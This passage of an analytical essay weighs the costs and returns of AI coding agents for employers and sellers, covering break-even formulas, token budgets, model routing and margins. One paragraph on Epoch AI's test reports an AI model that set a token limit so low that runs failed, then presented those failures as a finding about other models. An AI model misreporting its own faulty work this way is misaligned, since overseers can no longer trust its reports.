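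### Anthropic's figures on its own code

Anthropic's engineers probably use coding agents as intensively as anyone. In its prospectus, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

The 90% figure describes who wrote the code, and would be the same even if total output had not changed. The 45-fold rise measures only the output of code. With equal weights in the production function, 45 times as much code means 26% more finished software if σ is 0.25, and nearly seven times as much if σ is 1. Anthropic has not published a count of finished products or features that would show which estimate is closer.

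Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 175 times its quarterly average in 2024, so revenue grew even faster than code. But Anthropic also had better models, far more computing power and many more customers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of faster programming.

The figures are also a poor guide to what other companies will buy. Anthropic doesn't pay a supplier's profit margin on its own models, so its engineers can use them for tasks that would not be worth the full price to another company. Anthropic also bears the cost of its engineers' token use and earns no revenue from it.

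### Software that companies build for themselves

Much of the value of coding agents could be in software that never appears in public, such as a tool that one department builds for its own work. Malo and colleagues compare the costs of building and buying for a particular customer and task. Leaving aside things that are hard to price, such as control and trust, building is cheaper when:

writing + checking + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failures < subscription + integration + administration + cost of being locked in

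Suppose a company pays $20 a month for each of 40 employees to use a screen recorder, which comes to $28,800 over three years. It could instead spend $1,500 on a coding agent, $10,000 on staff time to build and check a replacement, and $300 a month on hosting and maintenance. That comes to $22,300 over the same period, a saving of $6,500, although one serious failure could easily cost more than the company saved. These invented figures illustrate a problem with expecting AI companies to take over the software industry's revenue. The software company loses $28,800 of sales, while the seller of the agent gains $1,500, about 5% as much.

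There is some evidence that companies are making this choice. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In it, 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped buying at least one product or feature because it could build with coding agents. A single skipped feature counts, and the survey doesn't show how much money was involved or whether the replacement worked.

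A larger survey of developers suggests that replacing paid software is still a minor reason to build. Among 13,338 respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey who build software in-house, 77% wrote small scripts and 63% made internal tools for their team, but only 19% said they were replacing paid vendors. Scripts and team tools may still be valuable because they can save staff time. But they can do so without producing a release, an app-store download or a canceled subscription, so none of the measures discussed so far would include them.

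Official statistics would also miss extra software that companies build for themselves. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis values in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so if the same developers build twice as much with agents, the official value of their work stays the same. Software that US companies built for themselves fell from 14.0% of private software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%, but these figures don't rule out a shift to building software in-house.

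In-house software is therefore the strongest reason to think that the release figures understate the benefit of agents, but it is also the hardest to check. Revenue depends on whether companies keep paying for agents after they finish their first tools. Maintenance could provide steady income, but a tool that works and rarely changes takes few tokens to maintain.

### From pull requests to releases

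Two results for interactive agents in the same study give a rough way to convert extra pull requests into extra releases. Releases rose by 20% and pull requests by 65%, so releases grew about 31% as much as pull requests. At that ratio, the working figure of 25% more merged pull requests would mean about 8% more releases. The low and high cases of 10% and 50% more merged pull requests would mean about 3% and 15% more releases.

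The 8% could be too high, given how close the release result is to Docker's. It could also be too low, because Microsoft counted pull requests that had already passed review, while Demirer and colleagues counted those that developers opened. Internal tools also don't require all the work of a public launch. For the full 25% to reach users, companies would have to speed up testing and release as much as agents have sped up the earlier work.

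## Checking whether buyers get their money's worth

A coding agent can cost an employer more than the software it helps build is worth, even if that software reaches users. An employer can check by adding up everything the agent costs over a year and comparing the total with the money its work saves or brings in.

### Adding up cost and value

The bill for tokens and licenses is the easiest cost to see, but developers also spend time checking the agent's code, repairing faults that get through and learning to use the tool. The value comes from work the employer no longer pays for, earlier launches and added sales. Earlier launches and added sales should be measured by the profit they add, because a feature that brings in $100,000 of sales but costs $70,000 to run adds only $30,000.

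The figures below are invented, for a team of ten developers who each cost $200,000 a year.

| Item | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Tokens and licenses, $1,000 a month each | $120,000 |
| Review, two hours a week each | $100,000 |
| Repair of faulty code | $30,000 |
| Training | $20,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$270,000** |
| Contractors no longer needed | $180,000 |
| Profit from earlier launches | $90,000 |
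| Profit from added sales | $60,000 |
| **Total value** | **$330,000** |

The net gain is $60,000, but an employer that subtracted only tokens and licenses would report $210,000. Review counts as a cost here because it takes developers away from other work. If the employer instead measured everything the team produces, that total would already reflect the lost time, and subtracting the cost of review would count it twice.

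People's time is still a large part of the cost. Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that businesses' token use follows the ordinary working week. Kharazian (2026) reported in *Addressing myths on business AI spend* that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Agents that worked unattended would keep going at weekends, so employees probably start and supervise most of the work. One senior Microsoft engineer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that a coding assignment often took five to ten clarifying prompts, at 10 to 15 minutes each. The engineer used the waiting time for meetings and reviews, so the assignment took up less than the full one or two hours of working time.

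### The break-even

A quick test needs only the monthly bill per developer, m, and the developer's yearly cost, S. The extra value needed to cover the bill is:

g = 12 × m / S

If a developer costs $200,000 a year, an employer who spends $1,000 a month on agents breaks even when the developer produces 6% more value. At $5,000 a month, the developer must produce 30% more. These percentages assume that the developer's work was worth exactly what it cost. If it was worth $300,000 a year, the increase needed to cover $5,000 a month falls to 20%.

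The same formula gives the most the employer could pay for a given gain without losing money. If value rose by 25%, the working figure for merged pull requests, the limit would be about $4,170 a month. If value rose by only about 8%, as releases did, it would be about $1,330.

Employers also need to apply the test to each increase in spending, because an increase can lose money even when the initial spending paid off. Suppose a developer produces $200,000 of value a year, and spending $1,000 a month on AI coding tools raises that by 10%, while spending $5,000 a month raises it by 15%. The first $12,000 a year adds $20,000 of value, but the next $48,000 adds only $10,000.

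### Why more pull requests may add little value

Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests with agents, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that the number of merged pull requests is not the same as the value they deliver. The count also rises when developers split work into smaller pieces. Developers usually do the most valuable work first, so the extra pull requests may be worth less than the others. If developers merge 25% more pull requests and each extra one is worth 40% of the average, total value rises by 10%. That supports a bill of about $1,670 a month, instead of the $4,170 it would support if the extra ones were worth the average.

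Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that "it's very hard to draw a line" between AI use and, for example, 25% more useful features for customers (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). He accepted that Uber might be releasing more software. His comment is evidence that Uber couldn't measure the return, not that the return was poor.

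### Budgets, contests and caps

Uber, which had encouraged employees to use AI by ranking their use on a leaderboard, spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. At Meta, an employee independently built a leaderboard too. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user averaged 281 billion. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Its creator took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it.

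Munis estimates that the top user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, based on a list price of $5 per million tokens. That is probably too high, because agents mostly reread text, which is billed at a discount. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that businesses on its payment platform paid an effective price of $1.15 per million tokens in March. At that price, the top user's tokens would have cost about $320,000 and the whole 60 trillion about $69 million, or roughly $810 a month for each of Meta's 85,000 employees. To cover that, an employee who costs $200,000 a year would need to produce about 5% more value. That isn't absurd, but tokens people use just to climb a leaderboard don't add any value.

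The move to usage-based pricing has also raised companies' AI spending, according to *Why AI Spending Is Soaring* (Daly, 2026). Willison (2026) uses about $1,000 of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, but pays each company only $100 through a personal plan that large companies can no longer buy. If a company paid full price for the same use, its break-even would rise from 0.6% to 6% per tool.

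By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 in October, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026). The Bain consultant Jue Wang gives a lower example of $200 per developer a month in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026).

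| Bill or limit | Each month | Extra value needed from a $200,000 developer |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's example | $200 | 1.2% |
| Uber's limit, one tool | $1,500 | 9% |
| Uber's limit, two tools | $3,000 | 18% |
| Apple's new limit, 21 working days | $4,200 | 25% |

These limits are high. If the 25% working figure were a gain in value, it would more than cover the spending of a developer who reached Uber's limit on two tools. Uber's engineers also cost more than $200,000 a year, and Willison calculates that the two-tool limit is about 11% of their median pay of $330,000. The limits therefore mainly stop extreme cases. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) describes one employee whose tokens cost over $150,000 a month, as much as nine developers at $200,000 a year.

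A company can overspend its budget for AI coding tools and still get its money's worth. Wang's $200 a month per developer comes to $48 million a year for a company with 20,000 developers, which no manager had planned for, but it is about 1% of what those developers cost. The growth in spending is more worrying. Wang says that clients' token costs have been doubling almost every other month. At that pace, the monthly $200 would become $12,800 in a year, and developers would have to produce 77% more value to cover it. *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'* (Hale, 2026) reports a forecast that AI coding costs will overtake developers' salaries by 2028. Agents would then have to double the value of a developer's work to break even.

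### Microsoft's license decision

In May, Microsoft moved to cancel most of its engineers' Claude Code licenses and told the engineers to switch to GitHub's Copilot CLI. Its official reason was consolidation, but sources cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* said that savings before the end of the financial year were a major driver. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) presents the cancellations as a sign that AI can cost more than the employees who use it, but Microsoft was replacing one coding agent with another.

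Microsoft owns GitHub, so few other buyers could save money in the same way. The decision is better evidence about how well Anthropic can keep its customers than about the value of agents. Copilot CLI had fewer features and was less popular with the engineers, yet Microsoft gave them only about a month to switch to it. Microsoft has since also set budget limits on engineers' AI tools, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

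### What Bain's survey measured

The most cited evidence of disappointing returns is Bain & Company's 2026 survey of 951 companies. Of those that measured their results, nearly 40% had cut costs by 10% or less, although the most common target was 11% to 20%. Axios reported this as 40% of all surveyed companies, omitting that the figure covers only those that measured their results. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* also gives the more favorable results, with savings above 10% at 43% of companies and above 21% at 14%.

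According to Carrier Management (2026), Bain's survey covers automation in general, including older software that follows fixed rules, rather than coding in particular. The companies surveyed had more than $100 million in revenue and came from nine sectors. A small percentage saving can also be a very good return. A company that spends $1 million on AI and cuts a $100 million cost by 5% saves $5 million, five times what it spent, but appears in Bain's lowest group. Missing a savings target shows that the company expected too much, but is weak evidence about whether it should have bought the tools.

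Bain's evidence on how companies pay for AI is more troubling for sellers. Ninety percent of companies are raising their budgets, but 44% plan to fund the newest kinds of AI partly with savings from earlier automation, and those whose savings fell short will have to find the money elsewhere.

### Companies that measured a gain

The clearest measured gain in Bain's report is from Amazon's finance technology team, which uses AI to track changes in tax rules. Each update used to take 26 minutes and now takes two, and experts accept 80% of the AI summaries unchanged. The task is narrow and repeated, so Amazon could compare the same work before and after adopting AI. But the task isn't software development, and the money saved depends on the number of updates.

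Claims about developers are larger but harder to check. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". If the value of the engineer's work rose as much as his productivity, the gain would be several times the cost of the tokens. But Bosworth was describing one exceptional engineer, and both of the tenfold claims that METR could check were exaggerated. AT&T reported cutting the cost of coding and other advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by moving work to cheaper models, so the figure measures savings on AI rather than the value of the work it produced.

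Ramp (2026) compares whole companies. The quarter of its customers that spent the most on AI more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while those that spent nothing grew 15%. The two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT, which makes the comparison better than most, but it still can't show that AI caused the difference. Fast-growing companies have more money to spend on AI, and some of the heaviest spenders sell AI products themselves, so the AI boom would have raised their revenue even if their own developers had become no faster.

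### Whether spending fell after the complaints

Spending slowed in the second half of 2026 but didn't collapse. Ramp's payment data are the most current evidence, and they record what businesses paid rather than what they planned to pay. In August, median spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell 9.7%, from $7,976 a month to $7,205. Ramp warns that this small group's figures are volatile, and many engineers take holidays in August. By October the figure had reached $10,200, and total AI spending had risen 1.65% from September to a new peak (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

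In November, spending on AI models rose by 0.6%. Anthropic gained 5.5% and OpenAI lost 6.2%. Total AI spending per employee, which also includes rented computing, fell in every group Kharazian tracks, possibly because of Thanksgiving.

Token use is growing much faster than spending because prices are falling. The average price per million tokens fell 21% in about a month before Kharazian's November report. If token spending rose 1% over the same period, businesses used about 28% more tokens. Most buyers therefore aren't giving up on AI, but their extra use brings sellers little extra money.

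Engineering teams still account for 72% of the spending that Kharazian can assign to a department, though their spending is below its summer peak. A typical firm's bill grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year as a customer, slowing to 6.8% a month by its eighteenth month. Even at that slower rate, spending would more than double in a year.

Ramp's customers may not represent the largest buyers. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by about 14% in October, while its token revenue from businesses on Ramp rose by only 0.5%. Many large companies buy Claude through cloud marketplaces, and those purchases could easily be missing from Ramp's data. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) gives a total far above the $16 billion estimated for the year to September, but it may define the market more widely.

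Most firms spend so little on AI that they have little reason to check whether they get their money's worth. The median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee a month, or about $196 a year. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), more than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so the sellers' revenue depends on whether a small group of heavy users finds the return good enough.

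### Where the gain goes

A team can become more productive without its employer becoming more profitable. According to BCG (2026), AI mainly lets people produce more, and companies have to deliberately change their organization to turn this into savings. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. One Microsoft engineer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues about splitting a huge test project into five files, a change the engineer would never have attempted before. The change may save time later, but it doesn't directly bring in revenue.

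Employees don't seem to be working shorter hours. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a study of more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track software teams. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests, but also made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. The study doesn't prove that AI caused either change. If a developer worked 5% longer to merge 27.2% more, output per hour would rise by only 21%, and the rest of the employer's gain would come from the longer hours. Researchers at Berkeley also found that employees at one US technology company took on more tasks and worked longer after adopting AI.

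Repairs also reduce the gain from AI coding tools. Google's DORA research team surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that greater use of AI was associated with more changes that teams had to reverse or patch after release. An employer that counts a faulty feature and its repair as two pieces of output will record a loss as a gain.

Customers may also get the gain through lower prices. Suppose a firm charges $100,000 for a project that costs $80,000 to build, and agents cut the cost to $70,000. If rivals use agents too, competition may push the price down to $90,000. The firm still makes $20,000, but without agents it would now make only $10,000. The agents are therefore worth $10,000 a project to the firm, although comparing this year's profit with last year's would show no benefit.

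### Whether employers hire fewer developers

Lower payroll would be the most direct saving, but the evidence for it is thin. Landymore writes that technology bosses have replaced staff with coding agents, but gives no number. Scientific American describes AI arriving after years of layoffs across the industry, so job cuts alone aren't proof that agents caused them. Uber's spending on research and development rose by nearly 17% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, to $951 million. That spending covers more than developers' pay, but the increase suggests that Uber hasn't replaced its engineers.

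A convincing study would compare developer hiring at firms that use agents heavily and firms that use them lightly, before and after the tools arrived, and separate junior from senior jobs. It would also have to account for fast-growing firms, which both buy more AI and hire more people. Until there is such evidence, an employer should count payroll savings only where it can identify the contract it ended or the vacancy it left unfilled.

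### Signs of a bad measurement

Targets for AI use are the clearest warning sign. Orosz reports in *The Pulse* that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasted tokens to meet such targets. Other popular measures fail in similar ways.

| Measure | Why it misleads | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | It counts a cost as a benefit | Cost per accepted task |
| Lines of code | Agents can easily write more than a job needs | Features that customers use |
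| Share of code written by AI | It can rise while output stays the same | Total output of working software |
| Hours saved, as developers report them | People overestimate, and may not use the time well | Work completed and contracts ended |
| Cost per token | It can fall while the bill grows | Total spending on models and checking |

Uber's later account of its spending shows the last problem. In August its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that four times as many employees were using frontier AI tools, that the cost per token had fallen, and that costs had not risen with adoption. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing. If four times as many users each consumed as many tokens as before and the cost per token halved, the total bill would have doubled.

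An employer with enough teams can run a better test by randomly choosing which ones get a larger AI budget for six months. Developers are less likely to refuse than in METR's trial, where many did, because nobody has to work without AI. The employer can then compare launches, repairs, overtime and total cost between the two groups. The test also shows whether the next $1,000 a month is worth spending, which is the decision most employers now face.

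## Deciding how much software work needs the strongest models

An employer with $1,000 to spend can have a cheap model do many tasks or an expensive one do a few. The Decoder reported that in one test of office work, the cost per task ranged from about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 with Claude Fable 5. Companies that sell frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, can charge a premium only for work that cheaper models do badly. Developers and analysts disagree about how much software work that is.

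### The case that cheaper models are enough

Much paid programming consists of maintenance, small changes to existing systems, and connecting programs to each other. Stephen Diehl, in *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem*, describes most software as "boilerplate CRUD applications, and uninspired data dashboards". CRUD applications create, read, update and delete records. Diehl thinks language models are very good at producing such code, but only well enough to pass a superficial inspection, and he expects developers to rewrite much of it once it is used in real conditions. The essay therefore supports the claim that most software is simple more than the claim that cheap models write it well enough.

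Unclear requirements and slow coordination can also hold a project back, whatever model it uses. *One Developer Is All You Need* describes a project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco in which one engineer with four AI agents delivered five features in three three-week sprints. The bank had planned six sprints for a team of four. The paper concludes that the limits on this way of working were "specification quality and institutional knowledge, not model capability". Undocumented rules in the bank's older systems caused the most rework. The engineer got through more work, but it still took 15 to 20 days from start to finish because of testing windows, accessibility checks and handoffs to other teams.

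This was a single project, and the engineer was also one of the researchers. The researchers also write that the models of August and September 2025 were worse than later ones at planning across several sets of code, so model capability mattered somewhat.

The division of developers' time supports the same conclusion. If coding takes 35% of a project, as in the earlier example, a model that halves coding time shortens the project by 17.5%. A stronger model that cuts coding time by two-thirds shortens it by 23%, a small further gain. But the time a job takes doesn't show how difficult it would be for a model, and a stronger model might also take over some of the testing and planning.

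Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI boom, argues more broadly that AI companies are all "building more or less the same product" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). If so, buyers have little reason to pay more for one model than another.

### Why routine work can still need a strong model

A job made of many easy steps can be hard to finish. If a model completes each step correctly with probability r, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the job, its chance of finishing a job of n steps is r^n.

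| Steps in the job | 99% reliable at each step | 99.9% reliable at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Under 1% | 61% |

The better model has a modest advantage on ten-step jobs. It finishes more than twice as many 100-step jobs as the other model, even though the two would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps.

The formula underestimates agents that can find and correct their own mistakes. A model that is 99% reliable at each step but catches and corrects nine in ten of its errors does as well over 100 steps as a model that is 99.9% reliable. Good automatic tests can therefore partly replace a stronger model. Getting each step right matters more when there are few tests or when faults appear only much later.

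Models differ greatly on long jobs. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, during which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow company rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day had 100 equally risky steps, which is a simplification, completing 69.6% of days would require 99.6% reliability at each step, and completing 20% would require 98.4%. The test covered general office work, not programming.

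Some heavy users report that stronger models help with ordinary tasks too. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) writes that Fable 5's improvement "showed up in the boring parts", including how rarely its output needed fixing. Jozefiak admits to preferring Claude and measured nothing, but less fixing is what we would expect if the reliability argument is right.

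Stronger models may also let developers delegate more kinds of work. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra before its release and counted it among the first models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who moved 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, work that would have taken a team weeks. Both accounts come from people with early access, and Anthropic chose its example to sell the model. There is still plenty of programming that models can't do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best score in July was 56% on MirrorCode, a test in which models spend up to weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch.

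### Cost per accepted task

A buyer can settle much of this dispute for its own work by comparing models on cost per accepted task:

cost per accepted task = (model cost + checking cost) / success rate

The model and checking costs are per attempt. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a strong model costs $5 and succeeds 85% of the time.

| | A person checks, $30 | Automatic tests check, $0.10 |
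|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $51 | $1 |
| Strong model | $41 | $6 |

The strong model is cheaper when a person checks the work, because each failed attempt wastes $30 of that person's time. When tests check the work, failures cost almost nothing, and the cheap model costs one-sixth as much as the strong one.

The two models cost the same per accepted task when checking costs

c = (p₁ × m₂ − p₂ × m₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

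where m₁ and p₁ are the cheap model's cost and success rate, and m₂ and p₂ are the strong model's. Here c is $10.30. For a developer who costs $100 an hour, that is about six minutes, and few people can properly review a substantial change in six minutes.

The most expensive settings are harder to justify. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. If a model at that price also succeeded 85% of the time, it would be cheaper overall than the $0.50 model only when checking cost more than $62, or about 37 minutes of the developer's time.

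The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, which may overstate the strong model's advantage. The Decoder reports that weaker models tend to fail visibly, for example by missing files, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but get subtler details wrong. If a reviewer misses one in ten failures from either model, about 6% of the work accepted from the cheap model is faulty, compared with 2% from the strong one. If the reviewer instead misses a quarter of the strong model's failures, its figure rises to 4%, which removes most of its advantage in quality.

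### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, for which it already knew what an acceptable result looked like (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get and made one attempt at each task without help.

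Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that such a score is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

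Hong found that none of the six models in the November test met the employee standard. The six included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general capability index.

When no result is acceptable as it stands, the success rate is zero and the cost formula no longer works. The useful measure is then how much repair each result needs. If repair time were proportional to the number of requirements missed, a result that missed 20% of them would take half as long to fix as one that missed 40%. The missed requirements are probably harder than average, so the time saved may be less than half.

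The October test partly supports both sides of the dispute. Leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and open-weight models struggled even with those. But Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Once a model can reliably do a task, a stronger model adds little, and cheaper models are likely to catch up. In cybersecurity, Epoch found the best open-weight model about six to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If the lag in coding is similar, a seller can charge a premium for a given task for about half a year.

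Buyers also can't choose the strongest coding model from a general ranking. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee scores GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but below it for software engineering (164 to 167).

### Anthropic's claim of a 40% saving

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Opus 5.5 "reduced customer costs per task by approximately 40%" compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo. Part of the saving comes from a 20% price cut, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). The model also uses fewer tokens. If every token were 20% cheaper, a 40% saving would require 25% fewer tokens (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6).

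For coding agents, lower prices probably explain a larger share of the saving. Agents mostly reread stored text, and Anthropic cut the price of doing so by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. If nine-tenths of its input were stored, the bug fix in the earlier example would cost $2.78 with Opus 5 and $1.79 with Opus 5.5, excluding the fee for storing text. That is 36% less for the same number of tokens.

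The claim is therefore plausible for typical agent work, but buyers can lose the saving by raising the model's effort level, which controls how much reasoning it does. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) notes that the 40% saving applies at the default level. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 costs more than its predecessor.

Anthropic's figure also leaves out the cost of checking. If the $5 model in the example became 40% cheaper with the same success rate, its cost per accepted task would fall by 39% with automatic tests, from $6.00 to $3.65, but by only 6% with a person checking, from $41 to $39. Customers would have to run 67% more tasks to spend as much on the model as before.

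Comparing prices per token between model families can also mislead. AllMind notes that since Claude 4.7, Anthropic's models have split the same text into about 30% more tokens. A price of $4 per million tokens is therefore equivalent to $5.20 under the older way of counting. This doesn't affect the comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which both came later.

### Which models developers use for coding

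The best public data on model choice come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Programming grew from 11% of its tokens to more than 50% during 2025, according to Dataconomy. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that by April 2026, Chinese developers of open-weight models accounted for more than half of the tokens from OpenRouter's largest suppliers. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that the volume of Chinese models rose sevenfold between March and August.

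American companies account for part of this. Dataconomy quotes Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, as saying that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". David Heinemeier Hansson, a founder of the software company 37signals, uses the Chinese model Kimi K2 for his daily work. Ma reports that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for its Copilot Cowork agent.

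OpenRouter's shares are not a reliable guide to the whole market. The service handles only 1–2% of the world's language-model tokens and attracts people who prefer open models, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). Sacra estimates OpenRouter's yearly revenue at $140 million. At a fee of about 5%, that implies customers spend about $2.8 billion a year through the service, or about 4% of Anthropic's run rate in August.

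OpenRouter's token shares also greatly overstate the cheap suppliers' share of revenue. Codesota estimates that the expensive suppliers' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much. At those prices, if open-weight models process half of the tokens, their suppliers receive about 3% to 9% of the money.

Most large engineering organizations still use closed models for their core development, according to Faros AI's *Best open-weight models for coding*. Faros AI sells software to such organizations and doesn't say how many use closed models, but its claim is consistent with the earlier survey that put Anthropic's share of business spending on coding at 54%. Frontier models therefore probably still earn most of the revenue from AI coding.

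Spending shares understate how much work has moved to cheap models. When a company moves a task from a model that charges $5 for it to one that charges $0.50, open-weight suppliers gain at most $0.50 and total spending falls by $4.50. Benchmarks may encourage more companies to switch. MiniMax M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used programming test, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the poor results of open-weight models at Epoch suggest that near-equal benchmark scores may not mean near-equal performance on paid work.

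### Routing each task to a suitable model

A company can use different models for different tasks. Routing software sends each request to a cheap or an expensive model, and Sacra lists it as a standard feature in products including Cursor. O'Shei recommends calling the strongest models only after cheaper ones have failed. Jozefiak instead uses Fable to direct the job and smaller models to do most of the work.

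Whether routing saves money also depends on the cost of checking the work. Suppose a company has 100 tasks for the two models in the earlier example. The cheap model can complete 60 of them, the strong model can complete those and 25 more, and neither can complete the last 15. The table gives the cost per accepted task if each model tries a task at most once.

| Method | A person checks, $30 | Automatic tests check, $0.10 |
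|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | $41 | $6.00 |
| Cheap model first, strong model after a failure | $52 | $3.11 |
| Perfect sorting in advance | $38 | $2.82 |

Trying the cheap model first nearly halves the cost when tests check the work. When a person checks it, the company also pays for reviewing the cheap model's 40 failures, so using the strong model throughout would cost less. Sorting tasks in advance avoids those extra reviews, but even perfect sorting saves only 8%, and a real router would save less because it will sometimes misjudge a task.

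Routing easier tasks to weaker models matters more to the company selling the strong model than to a buyer whose staff check everything. Perfect sorting cuts spending on the strong model by 60%, from $500 to $200. The employers with the best automatic tests therefore have the most reason to buy less from frontier companies, though they might otherwise run agents most freely.

### Work that supports a premium price

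The strongest models are easiest to justify when a person has to check the result closely, or when a long job has few tests to catch mistakes. Likely examples are large migrations without thorough tests, changes to security or payment systems, and faults that span several programs. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks that for most purposes it "will not be appreciably better" than Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token.

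Buyers have little reason to pay extra for the strongest models on short jobs with reliable automatic tests. A stronger model also doesn't help much when a team is waiting for a decision or an approval. The premium for a given level of ability can also disappear quickly. Only a few weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, Opus 5.5 matched it on most work, according to Anthropic, at a 60% lower price per token. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. To keep charging more, sellers have to keep finding valuable work that previous models couldn't do.

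In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think that the work needing the strongest models is concentrated in a few fields. They write that many tasks "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2", and built a test of 206 tasks in fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 19.3%, so stronger models could still do much better on it. They also argue that many of the people praising weaker models online don't work on problems hard enough to reveal the difference. If that is true of most customers, it limits how many will pay for the best model.

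Even if the routine-work side is right that most tasks don't need the strongest models, those models could still receive most of the spending. If 20% of tasks went to the stronger model at $5 per task and the rest went to the $0.50 model, the stronger model would receive 71% of the spending. But total spending would be $140 per 100 tasks, compared with $500 if every task used the stronger model.

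## Checking how much of the revenue sellers keep

The share of revenue that sellers of coding agents keep depends mainly on how much they spend on computing. Anthropic's prospectus shows that cost in more detail than any other seller's accounts, but its figures cover the whole company, not just Claude Code.

### Serving customers and training models

A model company uses computers for two main purposes. It runs finished models to answer customers' requests, which costs more as customers send more. It also trains new models and runs experiments, and the cost of that depends on its own plans. Gross margin counts only the cost of serving customers:

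gross margin = (revenue − cost of serving customers) / revenue

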